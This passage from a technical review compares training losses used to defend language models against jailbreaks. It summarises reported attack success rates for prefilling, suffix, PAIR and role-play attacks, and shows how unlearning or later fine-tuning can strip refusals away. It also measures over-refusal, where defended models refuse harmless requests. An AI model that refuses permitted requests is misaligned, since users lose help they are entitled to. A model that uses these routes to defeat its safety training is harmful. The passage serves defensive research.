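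A second version, W-DOOR, weights each token of the refusal by how much more likely it is under a safer model, such as one trained with DPO, than under the reference model. This gives more weight to words like "However", where an answer turns from compliance to refusal. W-DOOR also applies NPO token by token, which should help against prefilling. A loss on the whole answer can fade once the opening words alone have become unlikely, and those are the words a prefilling attacker supplies.

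Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and report large reductions in attack success, especially for prefilling and attacks that append an optimised string of characters to the prompt. In an outside test, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) evaluated W-DOOR on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with 440 harmful requests in ten rewritten forms, such as role play or an appeal to authority. Average attack success fell only from 41.6% to 35.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 9%.

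The two evaluations used different attacks, and W-DOOR trains directly against prefilling, so both results may be accurate. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko propose a rival defence based on DPO, which had a 13.2% attack success rate and a 4% over-refusal rate. Training on 150 harmless prompts from the over-refusal benchmark, separate from the 100 used for testing, probably helped lower the over-refusal rate.

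### Unlearning as a jailbreak defence

Other researchers treat harmful answers as something to unlearn. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reports that almost all the jailbreaks it tried had very low success rates against such defences, including its own method, Safe Unlearning. One exception was PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds. The defences also worked on harmful topics that were absent from training.

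The best defences made harmful answers extremely unlikely. Under Safe Unlearning, the perplexity of the harmful answers reached about 760,000, so a typical token had a probability of about one in 760,000. More attacks succeeded against methods with lower perplexities, such as RMU and ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers.

This correlation matters for choosing β, although the methods also differ in other ways. Lowering a 100-token answer from a token probability of 0.6 to that level means reducing its log-probability by about 1,300 nats. In the one-example calculation, NPO at β = 0.1 reduces the log-probability by only 76 nats in a training time of 10,000. Training on many similar answers can reduce each one's log-probability further than its own gradient does. Still, a β tuned for unlearning facts may stop the reduction too soon for safety.

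Later tests confirm that success rates vary widely between attacks. *JPU* (2026) retested Safe Unlearning on prompts that included 70,000 jailbreaks built from six attack methods, and measured attack success rates from 0.6% to 16%. It reports better results for its own method, which corrects the model along the paths that successful jailbreaks take.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim in *SafeLLM* that unlearning harmful outputs protects better than supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Their method also finds and neutralises the parts of the feed-forward layers that produce harmful text, so the result supports unlearning as an approach but cannot show that a bounded loss on bad answers alone would protect as well.

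NPO is equally effective at removing behaviour that a developer ought to keep. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a safe model's refusals as the negative examples, which trains the model to stop refusing.

### Over-refusal and later fine-tuning

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared three preference losses across eight model families, all trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Attacks succeeded least often against models trained with DPO and SafeDPO, but these models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. IPO, a variant of DPO that stops widening the gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers once it reaches a fixed size, caused little over-refusal but had little effect on safety.

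All three losses need preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't test NPO or D2O. It does show that β can be too small. At β = 0.01, DPO ruined the quality of Llama-3.1's answers, which made the attack success rate meaningless. A developer who lowers β to suppress harmful answers further should therefore check answer quality at every value. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found that DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers less likely. Their own loss counters this with a term that pulls the log-ratios of both answers towards zero.

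Fine-tuning a model for an unrelated purpose can also weaken its safety training. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained three models with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For the last two columns, the model itself generated both answers in each preference pair, and models that score helpfulness and harm chose them from 50 samples.

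| Model | Human-labelled pairs: after DPO | After harmless fine-tuning | Model's own answers: after DPO | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 | 75.4 | 0.2 | 71.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6 | 48.5 | 3.5 | 45.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3 | 86.8 | 58.1 | 84.4 |

Mistral went from being almost perfectly safe to giving harmful answers to three quarters of the prompts, although its training data contained no harmful examples. Using the model's own answers helped by only two to four points.

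Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues attribute the fragility to stock refusals. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". In a separate experiment, models learned a fixed refusal as quickly as an arbitrary sentence, which suggests that the refusal had little to do with the request's content. Natural replies that explained the harm lasted somewhat longer. D2O's anchors resemble those replies more than stock refusals, so they might also last longer, but the experiments did not test D2O or any other loss on negative examples alone. In unlearning, a few dozen examples undid most of NPO's effect, so safety training with the same loss is probably not much more durable.

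The Alpaca row uses the same model and dataset as Duan and colleagues. DPO left that model harmful on two thirds of AdvBench, although the average harmfulness of their own DPO model was below zero, which suggested it was safe. D2O's better score comes from the same kind of in-distribution test, with no jailbreaks and no measure of over-refusal, so it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a determined attacker or an unfamiliar request.

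### Two jobs with opposite demands

Safety and unlearning can use the same loss and the same kind of data, yet they want different things from it.

| | Unlearning | Safety alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer to a targeted prompt | Whatever a model that never saw the data would write | A refusal or a safe alternative |
| Effect on related prompts | Should not change the answers | Should extend to harmful ones and spare harmless ones |
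| How far bad answers should fall | To the level of a retrained model | As far as other behaviour allows |
| Standard of comparison | A retrained model, if one exists | Judges, attacks and over-refusal tests |

Safety alignment and unlearning differ most over generalisation. Training against answers about theft can also stop answers about bomb-making, which is what a safety team hopes for. In unlearning, the same spread is harmful, as when Peleg and colleagues' model forgot other facts about the space shuttle along with the Challenger disaster. In safety alignment, the spread should stop at harmless requests, which can share most of their words with harmful ones. Both tasks therefore need examples close to the boundary, which are neighbouring facts for unlearning and harmless questions that sound dangerous for safety.

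The replacement answer matters more in safety alignment than in unlearning. After a model unlearns a fact about a fictitious author, almost any plausible guess will do, and the model can produce one without help. But a model trained away from its usual answer to a harmful request may give another harmful answer, because the request still calls for one. D2O's instructions and DOOR's refusals both guide the model toward a safe answer instead. Refusals would backfire in unlearning, because a user could infer from a refusal to discuss one particular author that there was something to remove.
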